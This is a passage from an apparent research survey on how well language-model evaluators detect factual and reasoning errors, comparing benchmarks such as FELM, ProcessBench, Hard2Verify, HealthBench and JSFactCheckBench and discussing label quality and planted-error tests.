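FELM classifies every error in its mathematics and reasoning domains as a reasoning error. These domains contain 270 of the 785 false segments, so a researcher who rejects the broad definition of factuality would have to discard 34% of FELM's errors.

One argument for the broad definition is that an arithmetic error such as "Tom has 19 pencils left" is as false as a wrong date and misleads a reader just as much. Most people who ask a chatbot for help want to know whether the answer is right, whatever kind of mistake it might contain.

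One objection is that checking a calculation requires different skills from checking a date. Another is that an inference can be faulty even when every statement in it is true. In "Rome is in Italy and Italy is in Europe, so Rome is the capital of Italy", all three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. This sentence is factual if factuality means agreement with the facts, and an evaluator that splits it into claims will pass it.

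Researchers who reused FELM have differed on whether to include all five domains. *OpenFactCheck* (2024), which assembles a benchmark for fact-checking systems, includes only the world-knowledge part. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, also used only that part because they wanted claims that require external knowledge. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, used all five domains and counted flawed inferences as hallucinations.

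The broad definition is closer to what users need, but it makes the overall average hard to interpret. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 had an F1 of 63.8 in the reasoning domain and 25.2 in science. Someone choosing an evaluator for science answers would learn little from its overall average of 42.0.

The case for counting irrelevant answers as factual errors is weaker. Listing the Python book among courses is a factual error because it implies that the book is a course. In the paper's other, more doubtful example, a user asks for a country where most people love playing rugby, and the answer describes rugby as a national passion in New Zealand. The answer is on topic and nothing in it is clearly false, though a national passion doesn't necessarily mean that most people play. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) acknowledges that its fact-checking system cannot detect truthful but irrelevant responses.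 Such an evaluator would lose points on FELM for failing to flag irrelevant answers, which it was not designed to detect.

### Help from the annotators' own links

In the retrieved-text condition, evaluators read pages that people had already found, judged reliable and used to decide the labels. The condition therefore tests the verifier but not the search, which often fails in practice. GPT-4 would probably have scored lower than 48.3 if it had needed to find the pages itself.

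An evaluator could learn a lot from the links alone. The link for the question about the first woman with a computer science Ph.D. leads to Mary Kenneth Keller's Wikipedia page and has her name in the address, so an evaluator could see that "Barbara Liskov" was wrong without opening the page. GPT-4's F1 rose from 35.4 to 45.0 when it was given only the addresses, about three quarters of the total gain from retrieved text. Chen and colleagues mention that links often contain helpful information, but an evaluator in ordinary use would not be given these links.

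Xie and colleagues tested evaluators that run their own searches. In their system, FIRE, a language model either gives a verdict or, if it is not confident enough, searches again. Using GPT-4o, FIRE judged each of the 184 world-knowledge answers as a whole. It correctly identified 54% of the false answers and 86% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 70%. GPT-4 with the annotators' text had reached 69.7% on the same answers. Without searching, GPT-4o's figures were almost the same, at 55% and 86%. Xie and colleagues suggest that this part of FELM relies mostly on common knowledge, which the model already has.

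FIRE's F1 for detecting false answers was 0.63, the same score as flagging every answer, since 46% of the world knowledge answers are false. Xie and colleagues list 0.44 for flagging everything, but that figure is wrong for answers. It matches the share of false *segments*, which is 28%.

Xie and colleagues also examined 66 of FIRE's failures on FELM and attributed half of them to the dataset. They thought 10 labels were wrong, including one that marks as false the statement that choosing local, seasonal food can reduce emissions from transport. Another 11 items were unclear or subjective, and 12 were not claims at all, such as the bare name "Elvis Presley". The last group results partly from how Xie and colleagues used the data. A name can be a complete answer to a question, but FIRE takes only the claim as input. Chen and colleagues always gave their evaluators the question as well.

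### Do the results carry over to other models' errors?

ChatGPT wrote all of FELM's answers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator might perform differently on text from other models. Newer models tend to make fewer and less obvious mistakes, so an evaluator that does well on FELM could still miss many of the mistakes they make.

ChatGPT was also judging its own errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to its poor results, since a model that makes a factual error when answering will probably repeat it when checking. This is plausible, but FELM's results can't confirm it, because Vicuna hadn't written the answers and its balanced accuracy with a bare prompt was also close to 50%. Measuring the effect of self-judgment would require each model to judge both its own answers and the others'.

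Another kind of evaluator depends more directly on which model wrote the text. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looks for pairs of neighboring words to which a model assigns low probability, on the theory that a model is less certain when it makes something up. On FELM, three small open models scored ChatGPT's words instead of their own. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The method averaged 59.6%, and the best of the four alternatives tested averaged 64.9%. When the same models scored their own answers to TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the method reached 82% to 84%. Long answers are harder to score than short ones, so the change of author may explain only part of the difference.

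### Newer models on FELM

The scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because later models are much better at this task. The clearest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who tested a system called FINCH-ZK on all 847 answers without using the reference links. Instead of web pages, FINCH-ZK uses new answers as evidence. It has four models answer the same question again, in ten versions with varied wording. A judge then compares each sentence of ChatGPT's answer with the new versions, and the system flags sentences that the new versions contradict.

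| | GPT-4 with retrieved text (2023) | FINCH-ZK with Claude 4 Sonnet as judge (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, segments | 39% | 87% |
| Pass rate, segments | 95% | 74% |
| Balanced accuracy, segments | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| F1, segments | 48.3 | 56.1 |
| F1, answers | 56.9 | 74.3 |

FINCH-ZK's segment-level F1 was less than eight points higher than GPT-4's, which greatly understates the change. FINCH-ZK caught more than twice as many of the false segments. It also flagged about a quarter of the correct ones, although some of those may contain real errors that the annotators missed. At these rates, if two models' true error rates differed by ten points, FINCH-ZK would measure a gap of about six points and GPT-4 a gap of about three and a half.

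The choice of judge accounts for part of this. The same setup with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, had a balanced accuracy of 72.9% on segments. The system's scores on FELM may be inflated, however, because Goel and colleagues chose its decision thresholds partly based on its performance on FELM. FELM's labels have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

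No one appears to have published results on all of FELM for the leading models of 2026. These models would probably score even higher, particularly on grade-school word problems. At some point, more of the remaining disagreements between evaluator and labels would come from errors in the labels than from errors by the evaluator.

Accidental errors remained hard for recent models to detect in other datasets. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on real chatbot conversations, and the best had an F1 of 63.9%. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached 43.8% on sentences written by people. These scores are comparable with those on FELM only if the share of false items is the same.

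Some of FELM's labels may also have gone out of date. Zhuang gives the example of a claim that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors, which was false in 2023, when there were 93, but true in 2024. An evaluator that searches the web today and correctly accepts such a claim would be marked wrong against a label from 2023. To avoid this, Zhuang's system attaches a date to each claim before searching. Removing that step lowered its accuracy on FELM's world-knowledge part from 70.0% to 68.4%.

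## Testing evaluators on mathematics, medicine and current public claims

An evaluator has to work through the mathematics to check whether one line of a proof follows from the line before, apply standards that doctors have set to judge a chatbot's advice to a worried patient, and find trustworthy sources from the right date to check a rumor from last week. An encyclopedia can't settle these questions. Testing the evaluator also requires different labels, such as the position of an error in a solution or the day on which a claim was true.

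### Finding the first wrong step

FELM's 194 mathematics answers all came from ChatGPT. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is larger and more varied, with 3,400 step-by-step solutions from twelve open models. The problems range from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. The evaluator has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its first error is to treat cos θ as equal to cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so it arrives at 28 instead of 152. Zheng and colleagues ignore all steps after the first error because it is debatable whether those steps are correct. For example, if a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the later steps may follow valid rules but use the wrong number.

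Checking only the final answers would miss many of these errors. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources.

The labels came from people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three of them had to agree on the first error, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, even with five annotators. This made the labels more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the cases evaluators would find hardest.

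ProcessBench has its own measure. If a is the share of flawed solutions for which the evaluator names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions it accepts, then:

score = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

Zheng and colleagues call this measure F1, although it uses the pass rate in place of precision. An evaluator that accepts everything scores zero.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported a ProcessBench score of about 88 out of 100 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with 78.3, was the best by 2025 among process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still used ProcessBench, and a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model again had the best overall result among the models compared.

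These scores are a poor guide to performance on harder material. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same 72B model on solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems. Its score fell to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions to 80 problems, divided into 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling every step and marked 42% as wrong. To count as correct, a step had to be both true and justified, and it could not depend on an earlier mistake. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so an evaluator can't succeed by remembering the final number.

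| Evaluator | Single steps, balanced accuracy | Whole solutions, balanced accuracy | First wrong step, ProcessBench measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 66.8% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 2.5 |

The weak evaluators failed by accepting nearly everything. Llama's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones.

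Letting a model reason for longer helped, but taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B hardly did. A stricter way to combine attempts is to count a step as wrong if any attempt flags it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times this way and found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. Each additional attempt also adds false alarms.

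To limit false alarms, a test can cap the share of correct solutions an evaluator may reject and measure how many flawed ones it catches. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for gpt-oss-120b. With the cap at 5%, a plain LLM judge caught 54% of the flawed solutions on a set called H2V (apparently Hard2Verify), while the paper's own method, OSVerify, caught 85%. On FirstProof-Eval, at the same cap, the plain judge caught none and OSVerify caught 58%.

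### Grading whole proofs

Competition judges give each proof a mark from 0 to 7, so an evaluator that grades proofs has to decide how serious an error is as well as find it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this skill, IMO-GradingBench, as part of a suite modeled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The test has 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 problems, and a human expert has marked each solution. The evaluator sees only the problem and the solution, and assigns one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect.

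The best model in 2025, o3, chose the right category for 54.0% of solutions. The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad did so for 50.2%.

The same paper reports a much more favourable result for ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and marking guidelines. On the harder problems, its average marks for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' averages. The extra material helped, but so did averaging each model's marks over 30 problems, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as in FActScore's totals. A grader can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable on individual proofs.

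Researchers in 2026 mostly reduced proof grading to pass or fail. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) combined IMO-GradingBench with two similar datasets and gave the evaluators no reference solution. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt mattered more than the model. A strict, step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 27 points because it made the model reject correct proofs. The smaller models were also less consistent, often changing their verdict when given the same proof again.

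A reference solution removes most of the small models' disadvantage in judging proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave the models a reference solution and counted marks of 6 or 7 as a pass. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision on 87.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. The differences between the models could be due to chance, and a judge that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much per proof as Claude.

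Grayzel also combined three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs. When a proof passed only if all three models approved it, the catch rate was 93% and the pass rate 78%, calculated from the published figures. With a majority vote, the catch rate was 84% and the pass rate 91%. The unanimous rule would suit someone who wants to build on the result, and the majority rule someone who doesn't mind reading a few bad proofs. Even under the unanimous rule, human graders had failed about one in seven of the approved proofs.

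University mathematics is harder to grade. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts checked 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and marked where each invalid one went wrong. The paper then scored evaluators first on their verdicts alone, and then on whether they also gave a sound reason and identified the right error.

| Evaluator | Pass rate | Catch rate | Catch rate with a sound reason |
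|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at writing undergraduate proofs, but when checking proofs it accepted 62% of the invalid ones. A model that is good at solving problems is therefore not necessarily good at checking solutions. The last column matters for repairing proofs, because someone given the wrong reason for a rejection will look for the error in the wrong line. The rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts.

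Evaluators can also be tested on planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added errors by hand so that the solutions would lose a chosen number of marks. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. The best evaluator reached 0.66 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. The test has only 48 solutions, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.76 is uncertain, but the lower agreement without a reference is consistent with Grayzel's results.

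All of these evaluators are older than today's leading models, which may well do better.

### What a formal proof checker settles

Checking a proof written in a formal language requires none of this judgment. Lean is a programming language in which every statement has exactly one meaning, and its checker tests every step against fixed logical rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

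Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem expresses what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translates it into Lean and leaves out the word "two", the statement becomes trivial, because every such number is a sum of 2s. Lean will accept a proof of that statement, but the proof does not help settle the conjecture. Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), it defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it appears to mean. A person who understands the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, although this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

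Chatbots usually write proofs in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate them before Lean can check them. If Lean accepts the translation, the theorem is proved, but the original argument may still have been unsound, because the translator may have repaired it. When a translation fails, the fault may lie in the proof, in the translation or in a gap in Lean's library. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues described such libraries as far from complete for modern research, and wrote that formalizing a research result could take experts months or years.

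Their own method structures a proof as Lean does, but in plain words. A model rewrites the proof as a series of small units, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each unit separately. In one Olympiad solution, an early lemma shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. This mismatch is easier to see when the two statements are side by side than when a page of algebra separates them.

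On Hard2Verify, this method caught about as many wrong steps as judging the whole proof at once, with fewer false alarms. Its advantage was clearer on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, where it found more of the errors. The checker is still a language model, so unlike Lean, it can't guarantee that a proof is correct.

### Grading medical answers against physicians' criteria

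A medical answer can contain only true statements and still be dangerous, for example if it explains the causes of chest pain but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance. OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores responses against checklists. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. The grader, GPT-4.1, takes the conversation, the response and one criterion as input and labels the criterion as met or not met.

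Arora and colleagues tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with those of physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Its macro-F1 was about 0.71. Physicians also disagree with one another, so the researchers calculated the same measure for individual physicians, using their colleagues' decisions as labels. GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

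This is good evidence that a model can apply medical criteria about as consistently as a doctor. It is weaker evidence that a model can judge medical claims without help, because the physicians had already decided what a good response should contain. If a response includes a false statement that none of the criteria covers, the grader has no basis for deducting points.

### Public claims with a date, a question and a list of sources

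Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built JSFactCheckBench from questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Of its 85 questions, 24 concern medicine and health, including one on whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. Others cover nuclear energy, taxes, companies and history.

Niwa and colleagues collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven models and had a small model split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim, at about $7.50 per claim in total. They found 49% supported by the evidence, 13% refuted and 29% undecidable. The remaining 9% were opinions and other unverifiable statements. Of the claims that were either supported or refuted, about one in five was refuted.

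Answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Each label therefore holds for a recorded date, normally the day Niwa and colleagues collected the evidence, and the evaluator can be told that date. This avoids outdated labels like the one on FELM's claim about American nuclear reactors. The benchmark can still become dated, because an evaluator that searches today's web may no longer find what the annotators saw.

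A claim's importance is "main" if it directly answers the question, "sub" if it adds related information, and "irrelevant" otherwise. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a main claim, "Medical treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee" is a sub claim, and "Fire engines in Japan are red" is irrelevant. Only a quarter of the claims are main claims, but an ordinary factuality score gives all claims equal weight.

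The annotators could use pages only from a list of 1,397 web domains, fixed before the search. The list includes domain types that the Japanese registry reserves for government bodies, universities, companies and other organizations. It also includes recognized news organizations, companies listed on the stock exchange, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on subjects such as politics and disasters. Niwa and colleagues excluded blogs, along with two fact-checking sites that might have given away the verdict. The annotators saw up to ten candidate pages for each claim.

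A fixed list makes the labels easier to reproduce, but a reputable domain can still host a poor source. Roughly a quarter of the pages annotators relied on came from company websites, and a company isn't neutral about its own products.

The annotators needed a special rule for absence of evidence. If a claim says that an agency has *not* announced something, and none of the candidate pages mentions such an announcement, they label the claim as supported. This is sensible, but the label will be wrong if the search missed an announcement that exists.

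Niwa and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four small open models adapted to Japanese on the 1,738 claims that could be judged. The evaluators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The table gives macro-F1 over these three labels when the evaluators saw each claim without its question or date. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Evidence supplied | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
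|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that decided the label | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the same page | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten candidate pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

All six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among the candidate pages. A test that supplies only the deciding passage would therefore make these evaluators look more alike than they are in practice. The two commercial models' scores fell by almost nothing when the number of pages increased from one to ten.

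Even the last condition is easier than a real search, because Niwa and colleagues made sure that the extract from the cited page contained the deciding passage. The scores with that passage may also be too high. Annotators recorded no supporting link for the 559 claims labeled "not enough information". If the evaluators received an empty evidence field for these claims, that would have suggested the label.

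Stating the date had a mixed effect. It changed macro-F1 by at most 0.06, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the six models.

Adding the question and the whole answer lowered scores far more. The open models scored between 0.67 and 0.75 with the deciding passage and the date, but only between 0.33 and 0.37 when the prompt also included the question and answer. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from labelling 54% of claims as supported, close to the correct 53%, to labelling 93% as supported. The prompt had told the models to use the answer only to resolve references such as pronouns, but the open models seem to have treated it as evidence. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 5 only from 0.76 to 0.75. An evaluator that uses a small model may therefore do better with claims rewritten to stand alone, even though automatic rewriting can drop qualifiers.

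All six models were less accurate on main claims, the ones users had asked about, than on sub claims. With the long extract as evidence, the gap ranged from 4 to 12 percentage points and was statistically significant for three of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, so anyone choosing an evaluator by that score would have picked it, even though it judged only 67.0% of the main claims correctly, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1.

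The mix of labels doesn't explain the gap, since it is nearly the same in both groups. The gap may arise because the main claims concern the rumor itself, on which sources are less clear, while the sub claims often repeat well-documented background. With only 85 questions, the size of the gap is uncertain. The answers also came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Evidence in several languages

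Evaluators also work with evidence in languages they handle less well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 190 public claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article about it, from which another model had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict.

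| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

None of the claims is labeled as supported, so the accuracy figures can't show how often the models would reject a true claim. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right on 95% of the English claims, well above Llama's 80%. Shah writes that only refuted claims counted towards accuracy, but the published percentages match whole numbers of claims only if all 190 are included.

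The claims also differ between languages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of language. The translated versions are more informative because the claims stay the same. Translation raised Llama's accuracy by 39 points for Greek claims and 33 for Romanian ones, so much of its difficulty came from the language. Qwen gained much less. Larger models may have smaller gaps, but Shah didn't test any.

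Shah also altered the evidence. Changing details in the most relevant sentences lowered accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 22% in the milder version of this test and to 17% in the more severe one. Deleting the most relevant sentences lowered it to 56% in the milder version.

This drop is only partly a failure. If someone edits an article so that it no longer contradicts a claim, an evaluator that judges claims against the article should stop calling the claim refuted. Its verdict is then correct as a judgment of grounding, even though the claim is still false. To avoid the error, the evaluator would have to detect that the source is unreliable, perhaps by comparing it with others, but these models had no other sources.

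### Which errors evaluators catch and which they miss

Evaluators are most reliable when they can compare a short answer with a known one. Luong and colleagues' grader for final answers caught 274 of 275 wrong answers and accepted 517 of 525 correct ones. Evaluators get a similar but smaller advantage from the deciding passage in JSFactCheckBench, because they still have to interpret the text. In longer solutions, evaluators also catch weaker models' mistakes more easily. Three models wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify, and all three were better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

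They are much worse at noticing that something is missing. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a general claim but proves it for only one value. Human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted it. Seed-OSS-36B also accepted a solution in which Claude Sonnet 4 left out one of the cases it needed to consider.

Naik and colleagues traced many such misses to two habits. Sometimes the evaluator repeats the faulty reasoning and agrees with it, and sometimes it supplies the missing argument itself and credits the proof for it. One of their prompts makes use of the second habit: it tells the evaluator to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial. With a set of twelve prompts, each looking for errors in a different way, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest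 single prompt. Small models can therefore recognize most of these errors if directed to the right place. However, some of the prompts also led the model to reject more than a third of the correct proofs.

Evaluators can also misgrade nearly correct proofs. In *Hyperagents* (2026), ProofAutoGrader marked 98 "almost correct" proofs as fully correct. Luong and colleagues found that it could also be too harsh on correct proofs that used an unusual approach. An evaluator given a reference solution may penalize a proof for differing from it, but without a reference, evaluators more often miss errors.

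## Where the correct labels come from, and how often they are wrong

Meta-evaluation treats its labels as correct. If 7% of a test set's labels are wrong, an evaluator that makes no mistakes scores 93%, and one that repeats the annotators' mistakes can score higher. Researchers get labels by planting errors in correct texts, by having people check claims, or by having experts decide cases where evaluators disagree with existing labels.

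### Planting errors in a correct text

Anyone who puts an error into a correct text knows the correct label without hiring annotators. *Can We Trust the Judges?* describes four earlier tests built this way. GO FIGURE (2021) added errors such as swapped names and negated verbs to reference summaries, then checked whether the scores of ten metrics fell as the number of errors rose. Two common measures of word overlap sometimes gave the more corrupted summary a higher score. AdvFact (2021) used targeted changes to build 24 test sets for six leading verifiers. For BUMP (2023), people wrote 889 pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. FBI (2024) has 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories, only some of which are about facts. On average, LLM judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases.

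Gharsallah and colleagues, who ran their experiments in 2025 and published the full account in September 2026, also tested whether scores fall as errors accumulate, but they used answers to questions instead of summaries. Their program turns each correct answer into five versions, A0 to A4:

1. A language model paraphrases the correct answer. This is A0.
2. A grammar parser finds the phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities. The program skips any phrase that shares a word with the question.
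3. A language model ranks the phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top ones (for example, the top 80%).
4. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor phrases.
5. A language model replaces the first group with plausible falsehoods to make A1, then changes the second group in A1 to make A2, and so on up to A4.

One answer is about American independence. In A1, the date of the Declaration changes from July 4 to August 5. In A2, the year becomes 1781, in A3 the federal holiday becomes an unofficial event, and in A4 the colonies free themselves from Spain.

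To check the planted errors, Gharsallah and colleagues had an expert write the same five versions for 20 questions. At each level, two reviewers compared the expert's version with the program's without knowing which was which. They chose the one that better fitted the intended level, or accepted or rejected both. On the 80 pairs from A1 to A4, one reviewer preferred the program 20 times and the expert 13 times, and the other preferred the program 15 times and the expert 9 times. The program therefore looks about as good as an expert at planting errors of a given severity. The evidence is weak, however, because the reviewers gave the same answer on only 41 pairs, when chance would have produced about 36 (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.113). They may have been unable to see a difference between the versions.

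The main experiment used 100 questions people had typed into Google. All the evaluators were given the correct answer. The judges gave each version a mark from 1 to 5, while RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, split the version and the correct answer into claims and compared them. A cheaper variant of RAGAS used an open model to split the text and a small model to compare the claims. In the table, Kendall's tau is −1 if an evaluator always gives the version with more errors a lower score, and Pearson's correlation is −1 if the scores fall in a straight line as the number of errors rises.

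| Evaluator | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Cheaper variant with Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Cheaper variant with Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that claim-splitting methods track errors better than judges do. Llama 3.3 70B allows the fairest comparison because it was used in both roles, with a tau of −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 as the splitter.

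Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because the levels differ in how many phrases are false and RAGAS counts false claims. In the example about independence, the question was which country the United States won independence from, and A1, A2 and A3 all still name Britain. A judge that scored mainly on the answer to the question would give all three similar marks and do worse on this test. In another example, about who wrote "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", the first change replaces Stephen Foster with Henry Bishop. A1 can therefore mean a wrong date in one example and a wrong answer to the question in another. Some changes are hardly errors at all. In an answer on the division of Korea, A2 differs from A1 only in calling 1945 "a shifting" of the Japanese occupation instead of its end.

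The judges were also small by current standards, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well today's leading models would do as judges.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The reviewers compared errors planted by a program with errors planted by an expert. Neither group was sampled from the errors that models make by accident. BUMP used human writers because, according to *Can We Trust the Judges?*, model-made errors had turned out to differ systematically from human ones.

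A planted error usually changes one detail in an otherwise sound passage, and the rest of the passage can reveal it. In one case, the program changed the composer's name to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still said that Foster wrote the song while thinking of his wife. An evaluator could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about either man. A model that made this mistake itself would probably use the wrong name throughout.

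Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers, one correct and one with an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omitted qualification. Seven judges picked the better answer in each pair, and most scored above 90% on most measures. When a second model planted the errors, the scores changed, but the judges' ranking stayed much the same for invented facts, reversed logic and overclaims. Planted errors therefore seem better suited to comparing evaluators than to estimating how many errors they would catch in real use.

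Even a comparison between judges depends on which errors the test contains. On 245 hard items, each of which at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%. On the items with an omitted qualification, it scored only 59.2%, 11 points below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A test whose only errors were swapped names and dates would not have revealed this weakness.

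Planting the error in the evidence instead of the answer produces errors closer to natural mistakes. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered the source passages for 300 questions and had GPT, Grok and Gemini models answer from them. One passage originally reported a 48% jump in attendance in a women's basketball league in 2024. The altered version gave 35%, and the GPT model repeated that figure in its own words. About half of the 897 answers repeated the planted falsehood. The three models then judged the answers against the original passages.

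This design exposed a general problem with planted errors. The label recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted falsehood, but the judges were looking for any error. In 209 of 1,087 verdicts, they flagged an answer that had avoided the falsehood, which would normally count as a false alarm. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 of these flags. In each case, the judge had found another real error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear. The 25 were not a random sample, so they can't show how many of the 209 flags were justified. A pass rate calculated from such labels is still likely to be too low, because an evaluator is marked wrong for finding an error that nobody planted.

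### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verdict can match the label even though the evaluator has misunderstood the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) measured this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. The labels came from the publisher's index of replacements, so the study needed no annotators. The judge had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was current on a given date. It was credited with catching an outdated citation only if it said that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

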